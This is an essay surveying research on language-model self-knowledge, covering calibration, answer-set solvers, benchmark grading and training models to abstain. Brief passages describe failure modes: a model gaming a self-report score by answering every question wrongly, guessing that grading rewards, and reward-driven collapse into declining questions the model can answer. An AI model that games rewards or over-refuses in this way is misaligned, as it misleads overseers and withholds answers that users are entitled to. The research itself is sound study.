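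The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational agent cannot be blind to its own beliefs. A self-blind agent, in his sense, is ideally rational and understands what beliefs are, but it cannot know its own beliefs by introspection and has to infer them from its behaviour. His argument starts from an observation by G. E. Moore (not the Moore of autoepistemic logic) that it is absurd to assert "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will". Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore’s Paradox*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

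1. It is irrational to assert a sentence of this form, so a self-blind agent, being rational, would avoid doing so.
2. An agent that understands what is wrong with such assertions can also answer questions about its beliefs properly. In general, it would act just like an agent that knows its own beliefs.
3. Introspection would then make no difference to behaviour, and natural selection could not have favoured it in us.
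4. That is absurd, so there can be no self-blind agents.

If the argument works, a model that does not know what it believes must also be reasoning badly. Amy Kind objected that two agents can behave alike and still differ mentally. Barnett thinks the point about natural selection partly answers her, and he attacks step 2 instead.

Suppose self-blind George believes, on good meteorological evidence, that it will rain. He has left his umbrella at home, which suggests to him that he does not believe it. In an exam, he has to mark true statements in permanent ink. He marks the first, "I, George, do not believe that it will rain", because he left his umbrella at home. He later marks "It will rain" too, because of the meteorological evidence. An agent that knew its own beliefs would have left the first statement blank, so self-blindness does affect behaviour.

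According to Barnett, George would still avoid asserting both halves together because doing so is evidence that he believes the first half, and therefore that the second half is false. Asserting either half alone has no such effect. Barnett concludes that a duty to know one's own beliefs does not follow from the familiar requirements of rationality, so it would need its own justification.

This objection seems right. Shoemaker's argument also gives little support to negative introspection, where models more often fail. An agent that wrongly thinks it believes that it will rain says "I believe it will rain" but has no belief about rain to assert, so it never has to assert anything of Moore's form.

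### A specification for a knowledge base

An engineer can require a solver, rather than the language model, to meet the closure conditions. The language model translates a text into a logic program, and an answer set solver draws the conclusions. In such a program, "not p" holds exactly when p is missing from the answer set, so the solver accounts for everything the program fails to support, although the search may take a long time.

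In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) built a system of this kind and tested it with five models current in 2025. The model writes a program, the solver runs it, and the model then revises the program or approves the result. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 51.3% | 78.0% |
| Hardest logic puzzles | 24.2% | 71.3% |
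| Does a conclusion hold in every answer set? | 59.0% | 90.5% |
| Does a conclusion hold in at least one? | 52.9% | 81.0% |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7% | 82.4% |

Ishay and Lee also tried a solver for classical, monotonic logic. On the question about every answer set, it scored 35.8%, barely above chance. The solver could not treat a statement as false because nothing supported it, so it answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the problems, though that was correct for only about a third.

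The solver is guaranteed to find the answer sets of the program it receives, even if that program doesn't match the text. On three sets of puzzles, letting the models revise their programs cut the number that would not run from 360 to 18, but the number that ran and gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127. The solver gives no warning in those cases, so the system still relies on the model to judge its own work. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3. *ASP-Bench* (2026) reports that translation was also the weak point in earlier work, where the best accuracy on a set of 200 problems was 58.5%.

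Even a perfect translation would give self-knowledge only to the program. If someone asks about a village that the program doesn't mention, the solver can correctly report that the program contains nothing about it, although the language model may have learned the answer in training. This arrangement suits puzzles, timetables and regulations, where a text states everything relevant. It doesn't help a model judge which facts from its training it can rely on.

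### Belief in degrees

A model may give one answer a 99% chance of being right and another 55%, and have no idea about a third question. A yes-or-no K operator needs a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 90%, ¬Kp covers both the 55% answer and the third question. The best threshold also depends on the use, since an answer that is good enough for a pub quiz may be too risky for a drug dose.

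Any probability threshold for belief below 100% also conflicts with the logic. Suppose Kp means "the model gives p a probability of at least 75%", and the model gives two independent statements, p and q, a probability of 80% each. It then believes p and believes q, but it gives p ∧ q a probability of only 64%, so it does not believe p ∧ q. This violates the first condition on stable sets, closure under logical consequence. A threshold of 100% restores closure but leaves the model with almost no beliefs.

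One can instead add degrees of belief to the logic. In 2016, Vaishak Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque proposed a logic of only knowing with probabilities, which replaces the agent's set of possible worlds with a set of probability distributions over worlds. If all the agent knows is that p has a probability of 0.7, its set contains every distribution that gives p that probability. It therefore believes p to degree 0.7 but has no particular degree of belief in an unrelated sentence q. This distinguishes having no opinion about q from thinking that q is as likely as not. But the agent is still an ideal reasoner with complete knowledge of its own degrees of belief.

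Under a more modest standard, a model need only be calibrated, give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and decline when its confidence is below a threshold that suits the stakes. This seems the best standard for what a model has learned in training, because one can test it and adjust the threshold. However, it does not require the model's answers to be consistent with one another. A model could be well calibrated overall and still give 80% to p, 80% to "if p then q" and 10% to q, although the first two figures imply at least 60% for q. A solver is still useful where consistency matters.

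### Why grading can reward guessing

Training might not move models towards this standard if the tests used to evaluate them discourage it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. When a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

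They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, as on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. For t = 0.75, it is 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, while one with a 90% chance gains 0.6. Stating t lets the same model answer freely when errors do little harm and cautiously when they do a lot.

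The calculation describes an ideal test-taker and does not measure how much of models' guessing is due to grading. Kalai and colleagues explain the origin of the errors separately: facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model that has just finished training on that text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues think grading is why later training does not correct this by teaching the model to decline such questions.

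### Training models to report what they know

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on this skill directly. The researchers asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, much as George's exam separates the two statements. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and shifted the original towards the copies that scored better. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly reporting whether it knew. If only the reports had counted, a copy could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying it didn't know any of the answers.

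The table uses d′, which measures how well reports separate known from unknown questions, and the two introspection rates, calculated here from the published figures. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly.

| Model | Claims to know what it knows | Denies knowing what it does not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 20% | 81% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 69% | 67% | 0.92 |
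| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 85% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 71% | 69% | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 47% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 23% | 0.94 |

Before training, the small models mostly denied knowing anything, and Gemma's reports contained almost no information about its answers. After training, their reports distinguished known from unknown questions about as well as those of much larger models. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in this training, which told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know. The share of Qwen2.5 3B's responses that fitted its knowledge rose from 60% to 78%.

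Transfer to new facts is more doubtful. Park and colleagues taught another small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, facts about invented events and then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge rather than the familiarity of the question. But the share of correct reports fell from 54% to 49.0%. The model answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 48.9% by always reporting that it didn't know. Given these figures and a positive d′, it can have said "yes" for at most about 3% of the facts it got right, so its threshold for "yes" was too high to be useful on the new subject.

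### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for "I don't know". With that reward at 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% of questions to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. If training changed only which questions it answered, the model would have answered nearly half of the declined questions correctly. This is consistent with the rewards, which favor answering only when the chance of being right is above 65%.

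Granite-3.3-2B, the weaker model, ended up declining every question at the same reward. Even with no reward for declining, it declined 78% of them, compared with 16% for Qwen. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can produce this kind of collapse even when a rational agent facing the same rewards would keep answering the questions it knew. This can happen when answering every question loses points on average, as it did for Granite but not for Qwen. Training then pushes the model towards declining. Because the model uses much the same internal signals to decide whether to answer each question, it also starts to decline questions it can answer.

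The process is hard to reverse. If the model answers with probability s, the pressure from the rewards contains the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% but only about 0.01 when s is 1%. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but that pull contains the same factor, so it also fades as s nears zero, when it is needed. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

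Search agents have an additional reason to decline to answer, because declining takes much less work than a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a training method that lowers the reward for declining when the agent declines too often and raises it when the agent declines too rarely.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and state a confidence during training, and that developers apply a threshold only when they deploy it. The stated confidence c can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between c and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is

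0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c²

This is lowest at c = 0.7, so the model does best by reporting accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds this score to the usual reward for right answers and reports that doing so improves both accuracy and calibration. This training does not force the model to choose between answering and declining, so the graded standard seems easier to train for as well as more informative.

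However, a user can't tell from a number what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a small model both for declining questions that lack necessary information and for correctly naming that information. This comes closer to noticing a particular gap, but the gap is in the question rather than in what the model has learned.

### Setting a threshold without retraining

The easiest method is to tell a model that it may decline. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about obscure facts. Whenever a model declined, they made it guess, to see what it would have answered. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

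| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| Stated rewards, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% |

When simply given permission to decline, the model lost more than half of its right answers, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions under the same instruction. The method in the last row, which Zong and colleagues propose, lost far fewer. Its prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 70%. Only about 64% of the model's answers were right, so it was either overconfident or not following the stated rewards. The plain confidence threshold worked slightly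 better for this model, but the proposed method did better on the other two models they tested.

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold from data. In the version described in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model first responds to a set of questions with known answers, and each response gets an uncertainty score, computed for example from the probabilities of its words. If the model is meant to answer half of all questions, the threshold is set near the median score. The model then answers a new question only if its uncertainty score is no higher than the threshold.

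If there are n test questions and the target share is a, the chance that the model answers a new question lies between a and a + 1/(n + 1). Its chance of being right when it does answer is at least about

(share of right answers kept) × (overall accuracy) / (a + 1/(n + 1))

Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 test questions right, and 450 of those 600 are among the 500 with the lowest uncertainty. The share of right answers kept is 75%, so the bound is 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.501, or about 90%. If the uncertainty score were useless, the model would keep only half of its right answers and the bound would be about 60%, no better than its overall accuracy. The guarantee therefore uses whatever information the score contains and does not create self-knowledge. Xu and colleagues improve the score by measuring how much the parts of the network that store facts shape each response. Across six datasets, the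 answers their method let through were right 75% of the time on average.

The mathematics assumes that the model gives the same response each time it receives the same question, and that new questions are exchangeable with the test questions, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no special order. The bound on correctness also treats the accuracy measured on the test questions as the model's true accuracy, which is reasonable only for a large sample. The bound is an average over all questions, so a model that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on one subject. A threshold chosen with trivia questions carries no guarantee for questions about tax law. Getting that guarantee requires collecting tax questions with known answers and setting the threshold again.
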